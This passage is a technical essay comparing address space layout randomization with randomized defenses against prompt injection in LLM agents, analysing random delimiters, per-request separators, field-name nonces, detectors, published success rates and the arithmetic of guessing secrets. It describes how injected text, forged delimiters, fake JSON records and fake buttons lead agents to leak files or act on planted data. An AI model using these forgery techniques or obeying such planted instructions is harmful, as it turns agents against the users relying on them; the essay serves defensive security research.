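# What the history of address randomization predicts for randomized defenses of LLM agents

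## Address randomization, prompt injection and the defenses to be judged

Address space layout randomization (ASLR) is a security technique in which an operating system loads a program's code and data at random memory addresses. An exploit, which is an input an attacker uses to take advantage of a bug, then cannot rely on fixed addresses. The technique dates from about 2000, and most major operating systems include some form of it.

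Applications built on large language models (LLMs) read web pages, emails and files that strangers can write. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger puts instructions there for the model to follow. Since late 2022, some developers have defended against this by adding random strings, which the attacker cannot predict, to the model's input. Like address randomization, this defense leaves the underlying weakness unrepaired and hides something that the attacker is supposed to need. Attackers much more clearly need a memory address than a string in a prompt.

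### From an overflow to a missing address

Programs written in languages such as C often store data from outside in a buffer, a fixed stretch of memory. If a program copies data in without checking its length, any surplus overwrites neighboring memory. Many buffers are near a return address, which tells the processor where to continue when the current function ends. An attacker who chooses the surplus bytes can therefore choose where the processor goes next. In *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004) set up this situation for a test by giving the Apache web server a 64-byte buffer and a copy instruction with no length check, modeled on a real hole in an Oracle module.

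Early exploits put machine code into memory and pointed the return address at it. Some operating systems blocked this by ensuring that no page of memory could be both writable and executable. The attacker's input lands in writable memory, so the processor will not run it. But the overflow still lets the attacker change the return address and send the processor to code that the program has already loaded. Attackers favored libc, the standard C library, because every Unix program loads it and it contains functions for starting other programs and opening network connections. In a "return-to-libc" attack, the overwritten return address points to a libc function, and the bytes next to it serve as that function's arguments.

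To reuse a libc function, the attacker has to know its exact address and write it into the overflow. Without randomization, that address is the same on every machine that runs the same software, so one exploit works on all of them.

### What PaX randomized

PaX, a project that hardens the Linux kernel, sorts exploit techniques into three levels: introducing and running new code, running existing code out of its original order, and running existing code in its original order with altered data. Non-executable memory counters the first, and ASLR is aimed at any other technique that depends on knowing an address in advance. The PaX developers warn against judging such measures one at a time. An attacker can get around non-executable memory by reusing code, and around a defense against code reuse by injecting code, but neither bypass works when both defenses are in place.

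The design is small. PaX divides the memory of a process (a running program) into three groups:

- the program's own code and data, with the heap that follows them
- the region for shared libraries and other mappings
- the stack, which holds the working data of the current functions

When a program starts, the kernel draws one random offset for each group and shifts the whole group by it. The distances within a group don't change, so anyone who learns the address of one libc function can work out all the others. The offsets stay the same until the process ends. The designers ruled out moving memory in a running program because part of the information needed to relocate it is gone by then. Many network servers create a worker for each connection by copying themselves (forking), and each worker keeps its parent's layout because the kernel draws new offsets only when it loads a program afresh.

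An attacker who guesses an address wrong will most likely crash the program. A large part of the PaX developers' aim was to make attacks fail with a calculable probability and visibly enough to be detected. They recommend a monitor that reacts to crashes, though PaX itself doesn't include one.

They also described how the scheme could fail. An attack that needs no address works every time, and so does one that needs addresses if a second bug lets the attacker read them. Otherwise the attacker has to guess, with a small chance of success. An evaluator can assess a random string in a prompt the same way, by asking whether the attacker can guess it, read it, or succeed without it.

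Adoption of ASLR took most of a decade. Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight date the PaX implementation to 2000 in *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*. A partial version entered the Linux kernel in 2005, Microsoft introduced ASLR with Windows Vista in 2007, and Apple included a limited form starting with Mac OS X 10.5. Coverage remained incomplete. Windows 7 and Ubuntu randomized the main program only if its developer had set a compiler option, and the Snow Leopard release of Mac OS X did not randomize the stack, the heap or the program code.

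### Prompt injection and the missing boundary

An LLM receives a text, called the prompt, and continues it. The application around the model assembles the prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any material the request concerns. An agent is a model connected to tools, and the application adds the result of every tool call to the prompt before the model chooses its next step.

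Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, gives the example of an application that asks a model to summarize a passage containing a line that asks for a poem about a panda instead. The injection has worked if the model writes the poem. In direct prompt injection, the user adds the line and is therefore the attacker. In indirect prompt injection, the line is already in the content, such as a web page, and the victim is a user who asks for a summary without knowing it is there. Microsoft (2025) points out that the line can be hidden as white text on a white background, and that it can also arrive in an email, a shared document or the data returned by a tool. The poem is harmless, but the same mechanism can cause an agent that reads and sends mail to send the user's files to a stranger.

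The line can work because the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which Willison describes as a list of integers. Developers put labels between the parts, but the labels are tokens too. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, compare this with early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the voices. People who could imitate the tones made free long-distance calls, and the remedy was to move the signaling to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues consider the problem worse in LLMs, because instructions and data do not even occupy different frequencies and current architectures offer no straightforward way to build a second channel. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise considers delimiters and role labels useful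 practice but says they "do not create a hard security boundary."

Developers have narrowed the gap by training models to give more weight to some roles in the prompt than to others. The effect shows in the tests reported in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), where 0.2% of 935 ready-made injected instructions succeeded against an agent that ran on GPT-5.2 with no added defense. Nobody had adapted those attacks to this agent, so the figure is little evidence of how well an adaptive attacker would do. When the planted text contained no instruction and only imitated trusted data, such as a comment that appears to come from a project's maintainer, 49.1% of 108 attacks succeeded against the same agent. The model had learned to keep instructions apart from data, but had no comparable protection against untrusted data that imitates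 trusted data.

PaX used random offsets to back up a rule about executable memory that holds whatever the attacker sends, but a random string in a prompt has no such rule to back up. In its account of prompt injection, Microsoft mentions ASLR when discussing measures such as access permissions and blocked exfiltration routes, which keep a successful injection from doing harm. It classes its own randomized delimiters separately, as prevention, and calls them probabilistic.

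### How the randomized defenses work

Evans and colleagues give a general description of such defenses that also fits prompts. The defender draws a secret key $k$ and runs a transformed version $S_{T_k}$ of a service $S$. The two versions behave alike on a legitimate input $x$, so $S_{T_k}(x) \approx S(x)$, but differ on an attack input $a$ of the targeted kind, so $S_{T_k}(a) \neq S(a)$. An attacker who learns $k$ can build an adjusted attack $a_k$ that restores the original effect, $S_{T_k}(a_k) \approx S(a)$. In ASLR, the key is the set of offsets, and the hardware ensures that a wrong address leads somewhere else. With a marker in a prompt, $S_{T_k}(a) \neq S(a)$ holds only as far as the model interprets the marker as the developer intended.

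**Random sequences around untrusted text.** If an application always encloses outside text in the same brackets, an attacker can include a closing bracket in that text, and whatever follows will appear to be outside. An attacker who can't predict the bracket can't reliably forge it. The blog post *Using GPT-Eliezer against ChatGPT Jailbreaking* (Stuart_Armstrong and rgorman, 2022) suggested putting a random sequence at the beginning and end of the user's prompt as a "hacky interim" measure. Learn Prompting's *Random Sequence Enclosure* develops this suggestion into instructions to put the same meaningless random string before and after the user's input and tell the model that the input is between the strings.

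Hines and colleagues go further with a method they call datamarking, which also puts the mark between all the words of the untrusted text. In the randomized version, the application generates a new mark before each call to the model, describes it in the system prompt, and may also vary where it inserts the mark. Hines and colleagues assume that the system prompt has already leaked. With a mark of $k$ symbols from a set of $N$, the attacker faces $N^k$ possible marks, and a leaked mark is unlikely to be reused. They advise against using delimiters alone.

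*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that an injection has to guess and break the structure of the prompt. Its method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, picks a random pair of separators from a list for each request and wraps the user's input in it. It then picks a system prompt from a second list, writes the chosen separators into that prompt and joins the pieces. The method uses a list of separators because models respect some more than others. To find good ones, Wang and colleagues tested 100 designs against strong attacks, kept 20, had another LLM produce variations, and repeated the selection until they had 84. They selected for a low wrong-guess success rate, which is the share of attacks that get through even though the attacker used the wrong separator. The need for this selection suggests that the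 defense depends on how well models respect the separators as well as on unpredictability.

**Separators generated per request.** A separator that leaks stays in the pool, however large the pool is. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, therefore compute a new pair for each request. Their code joins the current time in nanoseconds, a session identifier and 16 random bytes, hashes the result with SHA-256, and puts the first 24 characters of the output into a marker labeled BEGIN. A second hash of the same material yields the END marker. Someone who can read all three inputs in a log can recompute the pair, so for production Dorzhiev and Liu recommend a keyed hash with a secret that stays on the server.

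**Nonces on field names and page elements.** This defense protects the labels inside the data with a nonce, a random value meant for a single use. Tools often return data as named fields, such as the sender and body of an email. In the version that Choi and colleagues tested, the software appends six random characters to every field name, and the prompt includes an instruction to trust only fields with that suffix. An attacker can still plant text that imitates an email, but does not know the current name of the sender field.

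For web pages, the nonce replaces the number an agent uses to refer to a button or link. Three of the web agents in the study number elements in order, so someone writing a product review can predict the number of the purchase button. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, uses random identifiers. This design is the closest of them all to a memory address, because ordinary program code looks up the identifier in a table before the agent clicks anything. If the identifier is not in the table, the click fails, however convincing the surrounding text is. No code looks up the suffix on a field name, so that defense depends entirely on the model detecting a wrong suffix.

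*DataSentinel* (2025) describes a separate detector model that examines outside text before the application uses it. The defender generates a secret random key, seven characters long in the experiments, and instructs the detector to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. If the detector instead follows an injection in the text, the key is missing from its output, and the text is marked as contaminated. The closest equivalent in memory security is the stack canary, a value next to the return address. An overflow overwrites the canary before it reaches the return address, so a later check reveals the damage.

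*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) runs each step of the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's task masked by a neutral prompt. The outside data stays in place in both runs. Actions that the user's task called for should disappear from the masked run, so if a tool call in the normal run closely resembles one from the masked run, the outside data probably caused it, and the system raises an alarm. An injected task may surface earlier in the masked run, so the system stores that run's calls and compares against all of them. MELON belongs in this comparison because the attacker cannot see the second run, but it uses no random secret, so there is no entropy to count and nothing to re-randomize.

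### Three positions an attacker can hold

How long a secret lasts depends on what the attacker can send and what comes back. A user who types into the system and reads the replies is best placed to discover it. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues describe such a user, who tries different inputs, watches the responses and gradually infers how the application assembles its prompt. Dorzhiev and Liu add a user who gets the model to print a separator in one reply and uses it in a later request.

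In the threat model of Choi and colleagues, an outside attacker can plant text by posting a comment or sending an email, but cannot change the system prompt or the user's request. Zhu and colleagues also rule out any view of the model's input and output. In practice, though, attackers can probably observe something in most cases. Microsoft notes that a planted instruction can make an agent call a tool or refrain from calling it, and if the call has an effect that outsiders can see, the attacker learns one bit. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists logs, stored memories and the effects of executed actions among the signals that published attacks have used. One bit per attempt can be enough, as it was when Shacham and colleagues attacked address randomization and told right guesses from wrong ones by whether the connection hung for 16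 seconds or closed at once. The outsider may be limited more by the number of attempts, since each one has to wait until somebody's agent reads the planted text.

The third attacker tests attacks on their own copy of the agent. Choi and colleagues explain that an attacker can learn an agent's data format by reading the source code if it is open, or by running the product on their own machine, taking the client apart and intercepting its traffic. If the format exists only on the provider's servers, the attacker has to extract it from the model, which may fail. Testing on a copy shows where the markers go, how long they are and how the model handles text without them, but not the marker value used in the victim's session. Attackers could prepare in a similar way against address randomization. Shacham and colleagues used a standard tool to work out the positions of functions inside libc beforehand,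 so they only had to find the random offset. Preparation helps the attacker more when the defense draws from a pool of separators, because the 84 pairs are in a public repository.

One person can hold several of these positions. Anyone who can open an account can study the product as a user and then attack other people as an outsider. So if anyone can buy a product, a low success rate for outside attackers who never practiced on it is weak evidence that the product is secure.

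The table compares the two problems part by part. The first two matches are the uncertain ones, and the comparison depends on them most.

| In memory | In an agent's prompt | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Address of the code to reuse | Random marker, separator or nonce | Uncertain. A code-reuse exploit needs a correct address. Text without the right marker still reaches the model, which may act on it. The match is closer for page-element identifiers, which program code looks up. |
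| Crash after a wrong guess | Injection that fails | Uncertain. A crash stops the process, and the kernel can detect it. After a failed injection the agent usually just finishes the user's task, and nobody notices unless the developer has added a detector. |
| Leak of an address through a second bug | Leak of the marker through a reply, a log or the system prompt | Good. In both cases the attacker no longer has to guess. |
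| One layout for the life of a process and its forked copies | One pool of separators for all requests | Good for pools. A marker generated for each request has a much shorter life than a PaX offset. |
| Positions inside libc, worked out on another machine | Prompt format, learned from a copy of the agent | Good. Both leave only the random part unknown. |
| Non-executable memory | Training that teaches a model to keep instructions and data apart | Poor. The memory rule holds for every input, while training only makes a mistake less likely. |

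## What happens when the attacker guesses wrong

An exploit that sends the processor to a wrong address normally fails. The processor finds no memory there, or runs bytes that make no sense there, and the program most likely crashes. The crash makes the attempt visible, as the PaX developers intended. A wrong marker in a prompt doesn't cause a crash. The model still reads the injected text and may do what it asks.

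A crash does not always stop the attacker. *Enabling Client-Side Crash-Resistance to Overcome Diversification and Information Hiding* (Gawlik, Kollenda and colleagues, 2016) points out that web and file-transfer servers typically restart after a crash, which allows another guess. Some browsers, including Internet Explorer 11 and Firefox, tolerated memory faults that would have ended most other programs, so attackers could scan memory without causing a crash. In these cases a wrong guess barely sets the attacker back, but it still doesn't carry out any part of the attack.

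### The published formula

Wang and colleagues found that attacks sometimes got past Polymorphic Prompt Assembling even with the wrong separator, and they accounted for this when estimating the chance of a breach. Suppose the defense picks a separator pair at random from a list of $n$ for each request. The attacker knows the method and the list, and writes a randomly chosen pair into the attack.

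- With probability $1/n$, the two pairs match. Wang and colleagues assume that the attack then always succeeds.
- With probability $(n-1)/n$, they differ. The attack then succeeds with a probability $p_i$ that depends on which pair $i$ the defense picked.

The average of the $p_i$ over the list is the wrong-guess success rate $p$. Adding the two cases gives the chance that one attempt succeeds:

$$P = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{n-1}{n}\,p$$

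In two examples from Wang and colleagues, 100 separators and $p = 5\%$ give $P = 0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05 = 5.95\%$, while 1,000 separators and $p = 1\%$ give $P = 0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.01 = 1.099\%$.

The second example changes both numbers at once, so it hides which of them matters. Rearranging the formula separates them:

$$P = p + \frac{1-p}{n}$$

$P$ cannot fall below $p$, however many separators there are. Adding separators shrinks only the second term, which is already about one percentage point for the 84 separators that Wang and colleagues published.

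| Number of separators | $P$ if $p = 0$ | $P$ if $p = 1\%$ | $P$ if $p = 5\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1.19% | 2.18% | 6.13% |
| 100 | 1.00% | 1.99% | 5.95% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.10% | 5.10% |
| 65,536 | 0.002% | 1.00% | 5.00% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1% | 5% |

If $p$ stays at 5%, going from 84 separators to an unlimited supply lowers $P$ from about 6.1% to 5%. A defender with 100 separators and $p = 5\%$ could lower $P$ to 5.10% by using 1,000 separators, or to 1.99% by cutting $p$ to 1%.

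The column for $p = 0$ is close to memory randomization, where each extra bit of entropy halves the attacker's chance of success. PaX gave shared libraries on 32-bit x86 processors 16 bits of entropy, or 65,536 possible positions, so a guess at a library address succeeds about once in 65,536 attempts. With the same 16 bits in a prompt and $p$ at 5%, the attacker would succeed once in 20 attempts.

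For an attacker who does not know the list, Wang and colleagues drop the $1/n$ term. Keeping a list of 100 separators secret is therefore worth one percentage point. (They keep the factor $(n-1)/n$, although someone who can never guess right is wrong every time and should succeed with probability $p$. The difference is tiny, 4.95% against 5% in their first example.)

The formula also assumes that a right guess always works. If $q$ is the success rate after a right guess, the general version is

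$$P = p + \frac{q-p}{n}$$

Hiding the marker helps only to the extent that $q$ exceeds $p$. If the two are equal, an attacker gains nothing by learning the marker. The defense may still work well, but not because of its randomness. An evaluator therefore needs to know both rates.

### Where the wrong-guess rate comes from

Wang and colleagues first discarded every candidate separator with a wrong-guess rate above 20%. The final 84 each had a rate of at most 10%, and their average was at most 5%.

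Separators of ten or more characters consistently did better than shorter ones, and explicit labels such as BEGIN helped. No emoji separator brought the attack success rate below 10%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to models treating emoji as decoration. An attacker who has the list can guess a long separator as easily as a short one, so long separators presumably do better because the model is less likely to overlook them.

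The wording of the system prompt mattered even more. Wang and colleagues wrote five versions of the instruction that explains the separators and tested each on an agent running GPT-3.5. They used the same separator list every time, so the attacker's uncertainty didn't change. The share of attacks that succeeded ranged from 21.24% with the best wording to 94.55% (312 of 330) with the worst.

For the main test, they combined the best separators with the best wording in an agent that summarized text. They collected attack samples of 12 kinds from earlier research and added variants so that each kind had at least 100, for a total of 1,200. They ran each sample five times on each of four models. Of the 6,000 attempts on each model, 1.83% succeeded against GPT-3.5, 1.92% against GPT-4, 4.28% against DeepSeek-V3 and 8.17% against Llama 3.3 70B.

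These figures are better read as estimates of $p$ than of $P$, because most of the samples were ready-made attacks not adapted to this defense. Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. The figures may also be somewhat low, because the separators were selected using attacks from the same collection as the test attacks.

The averages also combine kinds of attack with very different success rates. On Llama, attacks that ask the model to play a role succeeded in 33.4% of attempts, and those that tell it to disregard earlier instructions succeeded in 25.2%. Attacks that append a string of random-looking characters never succeeded. An attacker can use whichever kind works best, so for an agent running on Llama, 33% is a more realistic starting estimate than 8%.

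Later results on the same Llama model were much worse. Dorzhiev and Liu tried a newer attack that combines altered spelling with a claim of urgency, and it succeeded in 88 of 100 attempts against the list of 84. A payload-splitting attack, which delivers its instruction in pieces, succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, although Wang and colleagues had measured an average success rate of 1.6% for attacks of that kind. So the wrong-guess rate depends on the model and the particular attack as well as the separator.

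The newer attack still succeeded in 38 of 100 attempts against separators that were newly generated for each request and that nobody could realistically guess. No separator had leaked in either condition, and according to the formula, unpredictability could account for only about one percentage point of the drop from 88% to 38%. The new separators probably did better for some other reason, perhaps their length or labels. On a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the success rate fell from 45% to 38%, which is within statistical error.

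### Why a model may obey text behind the wrong marker

Many attacks don't try to imitate the marker. Hines and colleagues tested one such attack by putting an instruction to reply with a certain keyword into 1,000 documents. About 60% of these attacks worked on GPT-3.5-Turbo without a defense, and delimiters around the document cut that roughly in half. When the marker also appeared between all the words, 3.1% succeeded in a summarization task. The choice of symbol made little difference. The gain came from repeating the marker, which presumably helped the model keep track of where the text came from.

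*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers an explanation. Chat models use built-in tags to label each part of the prompt as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. To find out what a model does with these tags, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the tags themselves.

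They then took 200 real conversations, moved text written by users into tool tags, and applied the probe. If the model relied on the tags, the probe should have identified the text as tool output. On all four models, it instead gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of coming from a user, and never more than 20% of coming from a tool. The models seem to judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds.

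Ye and colleagues found that attacks worked more often when a probe rated their text as more like user text. They framed one fixed command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in 212 different ways and made 1,000 attempts on an agent. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts that the probe rated least like user text and 70% of those it rated most like user text.

Ye and colleagues studied built-in tags, not random markers, on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Built-in tags appear throughout a model's training, while a random marker may appear for the first time in the current prompt. If a model often disregards its built-in tags, there is little reason to expect a random marker to have a stronger effect. An attacker's wrong guess then matters little, because the model was not relying on the marker.

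### A nonce tested with right and wrong guesses

Choi and colleagues measured the attack's success separately for right and wrong guesses. They gave six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google simulated tool results and asked simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or which identifier belongs to the Submit button. In the tests, 112 cases used named fields in JSON, a common data format, and 45 used web page elements. The attacker planted false data in a part of the result that outsiders can write to, and the attack succeeded if the model returned that data as its answer.

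When field names or page elements had the six-character nonce, the attacker used the original names and numbers, included the right nonce, or included a wrong one.

| Share of attacks that succeeded, range over six models | No defense | Nonce, no guess | Nonce, right guess | Nonce, wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON fields | 31.3–43.3% | 0–3.0% | 0–3.0% | 0–1.5% |
| Web page elements | 33.3–100% | 0% | 60–100% | 0% |

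On web pages, the nonce worked much as a random address does. The attack plants a fake button with the identifier of a real one, so that an agent trying to click the fake button clicks the real one instead. If the attacker guesses the identifier wrong, it matches no button and the attack fails. In the formula, $p$ is close to 0 and $q$ is high, so the protection here comes from the secret, and a longer nonce helps. Newer models still need such protection. Choi reports in *Agent Data Injection* that the attack on Claude for Chrome, which numbers its elements in order, still works with Claude Opus 4.8.

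On four of the six models, attacks that used the right nonce succeeded more often than attacks on an agent with no defense. The rate rose from 33.3% to 73.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 60% to 93.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choi and colleagues do not discuss this. Perhaps a random identifier makes a fake entry look more authentic, although with so few test cases, some of the rise could be chance. Evaluators should at least not assume that an agent whose nonce has leaked is as safe as one with no defense.

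The JSON results are harder to explain, because a right guess gained the attacker essentially nothing. If secrecy had been protecting the model, attacks with the right nonce should have succeeded about as often as attacks on an undefended model, in 31% to 43% of cases. The percentages are consistent with 67 attacked cases per model, so a rate of 3.0% is two successes, and the small differences between the three conditions are not meaningful.

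Choi and colleagues take the low rate after a correct guess as confirmation that randomization works for such formats, but they don't explain how. The defense did work in this test, but unpredictability can't be the reason, since the attacker had guessed the suffix. The most likely cause is the instruction added for JSON, which tells the model to trust only fields with the correct suffix. It may have made the models stricter about which text they treat as a field. Rerunning the test with the same instruction and a fixed suffix that the attacker knows would show whether the random characters contribute anything.

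Other defenses are designed to work without secrecy. *LTBD* (2026) describes four delimiters whose internal representations the developer trains so that the model treats them as trust boundaries. The attacker in its test knew all four and forged them in five ways. Even the most successful forgery was barely more effective than an injection without delimiters. However, the training data included the same five forgeries, so the test is weak evidence about how well the defense handles others.

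### When a near miss is good enough

A guess at an address usually has to be exactly right. An attacker can make some near misses work by filling memory with copies of the payload, but the PaX developers calculated that covering the whole random range of one region on a 32-bit x86 machine would take 256 MB of data. Classic injection attacks on databases require the same precision, because the query parser treats only the correct character as a quotation mark.

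Language models are more tolerant of wrong guesses. Choi and colleagues imitated the structure of JSON with the wrong characters and tested these attacks on GPT-5.2 without the nonce. The standard attack, which uses quotation marks that the software has already escaped with a backslash, succeeded in 41.8% of cases. Attacks with curly quotation marks succeeded in 43.3%, and attacks with dollar signs in 38.8%. On web pages, the exact brackets worked every time, while other brackets and symbols worked in 20% to 53.3% of cases.

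The overall structure of the forgery mattered more than the characters in it. Across the six models, a complete fake record succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases, while loose fake fields succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%.

This leniency also makes attacks harder to filter out without damaging harmless input. A filter that removes only the real delimiters misses the imitations, so Choi and colleagues had to strip quotation marks, brackets and similar characters in general. That stopped nearly all the JSON attacks, but it also damaged web addresses and file paths. The models' accuracy on harmless JSON questions fell from 81–85% to 68–72%.

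*StruQ* (2024) provides earlier evidence from two small, undefended models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. The attacks imitated the delimiters that separate instructions from data in the prompt. Injected instructions without delimiters succeeded 5% to 6% of the time. Delimiters unrelated to the real ones raised the rate to 29% on Llama and 71% on Mistral. The exact delimiters reached 96% on both models, as did the best near miss, which differed only in details such as capitalization, spacing or a typo.

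The formula for Polymorphic Prompt Assembling treats every guess as either right or wrong. If a near miss works as well as a right guess, the attacker effectively has fewer than $n$ possibilities to guess among. This could affect lists like Wang and colleagues', whose 84 separators were derived from 20 and may resemble one another. It matters less for a nonce, because two random strings rarely look alike and the six models almost never accepted a wrong suffix.

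StruQ defends against guesses that are close to the real delimiters without keeping those delimiters secret. It uses reserved tokens as delimiters, and ordinary program code removes them from outside data. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions only in the part of the prompt meant for them. With these defenses, attacks using delimiters similar to the real ones succeeded in at most 1% of cases, and those using unrelated delimiters succeeded in none. Attacks found by automated search still succeeded in 9% to 58% of cases.

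### The same nonce in a working agent

The JSON questions were short, and answering them was the models' only task. Choi and colleagues also tested the nonce on field names in a GPT-5.2 agent that carried out simulated office, banking, messaging and travel tasks. The defense helped much less there, reducing the success rate of 108 attacks with planted data from 49.1% to 28.7%.

The nonce stopped attacks that needed the agent to read one particular field, because the attacker could not reproduce that field's name. The attacks that still worked added a fake entry, such as an extra transaction in an account history, to a list that the agent processed as a whole. When the user asked for the total, the agent included the fake transaction even though its nonce was wrong. A longer nonce would not have stopped these attacks, because they did not depend on any field name.

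This explanation may be incomplete. Models also had to count the entries in a list in the short questions, and the nonce still worked there. The description of the agent test mentions the nonce on field names but not the instruction to trust only fields that carry it. If the agent never received that instruction, that would explain part of the gap and fit the suspicion that the instruction was what protected the models in the shorter test.

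An ordinary program that parsed the account history as JSON and added up the amounts would not have made the agent's mistake. The parser would have read the fake transaction as text inside another field, so the program would have left it out of the total, with or without a nonce.

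## How much randomness there is and how many guesses the attacker gets

When Choi and colleagues put nonces on web page elements, every attack with a wrong guess failed. The strength of such a defense depends on how many values the secret can take and how many guesses the attacker gets. Attackers have been testing both limits on address randomization since at least 2004. Many prompt injections don't need the secret, and repeating them helps the attacker in a different way.

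### Sixteen bits in 216 seconds

On 32-bit x86 processors, PaX randomized 16 bits in the address of the program's own code, 16 in the address of the shared library region and 24 in the address of the stack. Shacham and colleagues needed to find only 16 of these 56 bits.

An ordinary return-to-libc attack needs an address in libc and another on the stack. Shacham and colleagues calculate that an attacker faces 40 bits of randomness when guessing the two together and 25 when guessing one after the other. Their own attack did not need the stack address. PaX shifts the whole stack but does not rearrange its contents, and the program had left a pointer to the attacker's data a short distance from the overflow. The attack used that pointer, so only the 16-bit libc offset remained unknown. An evaluator should therefore count only the bits that an attacker has to guess on the easiest route.

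Over ten runs against an Apache server on a local network, the attack took between 29 and 810 seconds, with an average of 216. Each guess used about 200 bytes of network traffic, so trying all 65,536 offsets would have used only 12.8 MB. An average search needs 32,768 guesses, or about 150 a second. The number of connections Apache would handle at once limited the speed.

PaX could not have randomized many more bits on these machines. Of the 32 bits in an address, 12 give the position within a page of memory, and the operating system can't easily randomize those. PaX didn't randomize the top four so that programs could still reserve large blocks of memory. Randomizing those four as well would have made the attack take 16 times as long, or just under an hour.

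### What changing the secret adds

Shacham and colleagues calculated that changing the secret more often adds at most one bit of security against guessing, which means it at most doubles the average number of guesses an attacker needs.

Suppose the secret has $n$ bits, and therefore $N = 2^n$ equally likely values, and that each guess tells the attacker only whether the whole value was right. If the secret stays the same, the attacker can cross off every value that fails. The chance that the first success comes on guess number $t$ is

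$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdots\frac{N-t+1}{N-t+2}\cdot\frac{1}{N-t+1}=\frac{1}{N}$$

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. Success is equally likely on every guess from the first to the last, so the average is $(N+1)/2$, or about $2^{n-1}$.

If the defender draws a new secret after every guess, the attacker gains nothing by ruling out values already tried. Each guess succeeds with probability $1/N$, and the average number of guesses is $N = 2^n$. Redrawing the secret therefore doubles the attacker's work, as one extra bit of entropy would. For PaX, the average rises from 32,768 guesses to 65,536. Some servers already worked this way, because a server that runs as a single process crashes on every wrong guess and restarts with a new layout.

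The average leaves out a small benefit for the defender. An attacker is certain to find a fixed secret within $N$ guesses, but has a 37% chance of not finding a changing one in that many. But an attacker who can make only a few guesses does about equally well in both cases, because $k$ guesses succeed with a probability of about $k/N$ when $k$ is much smaller than $N$. If an outsider can plant only a few hundred texts and the marker has billions of possible values, a fresh marker for every request adds almost no protection against guessing and is mainly useful against leaks.

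### Alarms that count crashes

The PaX developers recommended a monitor that reacts to crashes. Shacham and colleagues went through the possible reactions and found a problem with each.

A monitor can alert an administrator, but the attack would usually be over before anyone worked out what was happening. It can shut the server down, but then anyone able to crash the program can keep the site offline. An estimate from 2000 put the cost of downtime for Amazon at about $180,000 an hour. Blocking the computer that sends the bad requests fails against an attacker who controls hundreds of thousands of hijacked machines and uses each one only once.

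A threshold doesn't solve the problem either. If the monitor reacts to ten crashes in a minute, the attacker can make nine guesses a minute indefinitely. At that rate, 32,768 guesses take about two and a half days, and searching the whole range takes about five.

Still, the alarm has made the attack about a thousand times slower, which may allow enough time to install a patch. The objection is strong mainly because a 16-bit secret is so small. With a 40-bit secret, the same alarm would stretch the average attack to more than 100,000 years. An attack's duration is the number of guesses divided by the guessing rate, so limiting the rate helps most when the secret is already large.

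An alarm on an agent would have the same difficulties, and the developer would also have to build something that recognizes a failed injection. If the agent stops whenever it finds a forged marker, anyone who can post a comment can stop it.

### Guessing a secret piece by piece

The one-bit result assumes that a guess is either completely right or useless. Some systems reveal when part of a guess is right, and in those systems a long secret may be hardly safer than a short one.

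*Where's the FEEB?* (Sovarel, Evans and Paul, 2005) showed this for instruction-set randomization, a relative of ASLR that encrypts a program's machine code with a secret key. The computer decrypts each instruction just before running it, so code an attacker injects without the key decrypts to nonsense. One published design used a 32-bit key, and guessing the whole key at once would take about two billion tries on average.

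Sovarel and colleagues guessed the key one byte at a time. Some x86 instructions are one byte long, so an attacker who knows one byte of the key can inject a working instruction. A byte has 256 possible values, so guessing four bytes this way takes at most $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ guesses. In general, a secret made of $m$ pieces with $b$ values each has $b^m$ possible values, but an attacker who can confirm each piece separately needs at most $m \times b$ guesses.

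A second design used a key as long as the program, but the attacker needed only the part of the key that covered the injected code. Sovarel and colleagues reduced this part to 100 bytes (800 bits) and estimated that an attacker could break enough of the key to infect a server in about six minutes.

The method works only if the attacker can see from outside that a partial guess was right, and if the key stays the same through all the crashes. Sovarel and colleagues chose instructions that made the server carry on normally or hang when the guess was right, while a wrong guess usually crashed it. Some wrong guesses looked right by chance, so the attack needed extra attempts to rule them out. Picking a new key after each crash is worth far more than one bit here, because it makes every piece of the key the attacker has confirmed useless.

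*Hacking Blind* (Bittau et al., 2014) used the same approach against 64-bit servers. Its attack, Blind ROP, is named after return-oriented programming, which strings together fragments of a program's existing code. The attacker finds the stack canary and a return address by overwriting them one byte at a time and watching whether the server's worker process crashes. Forked workers inherit both the canary and the memory layout from their parent, so a byte that doesn't crash one worker is right for all of them. An attacker can therefore find an eight-byte value in at most $8 \times 256 = 2{,}048$ guesses.

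An attacker could guess a prompt marker piece by piece only if the same marker appeared in many requests and a partly correct guess worked visibly better than a completely wrong one. Using a new nonce for each request prevents this. So does an identifier that program code looks up in a table, because the lookup returns either a match or nothing. A fixed marker that only the model checks may not prevent it. In the StruQ tests on small undefended models, near misses worked about as well as the exact delimiters, so a developer can't assume that a model treats every wrong marker alike.

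### Address entropy on 64-bit machines

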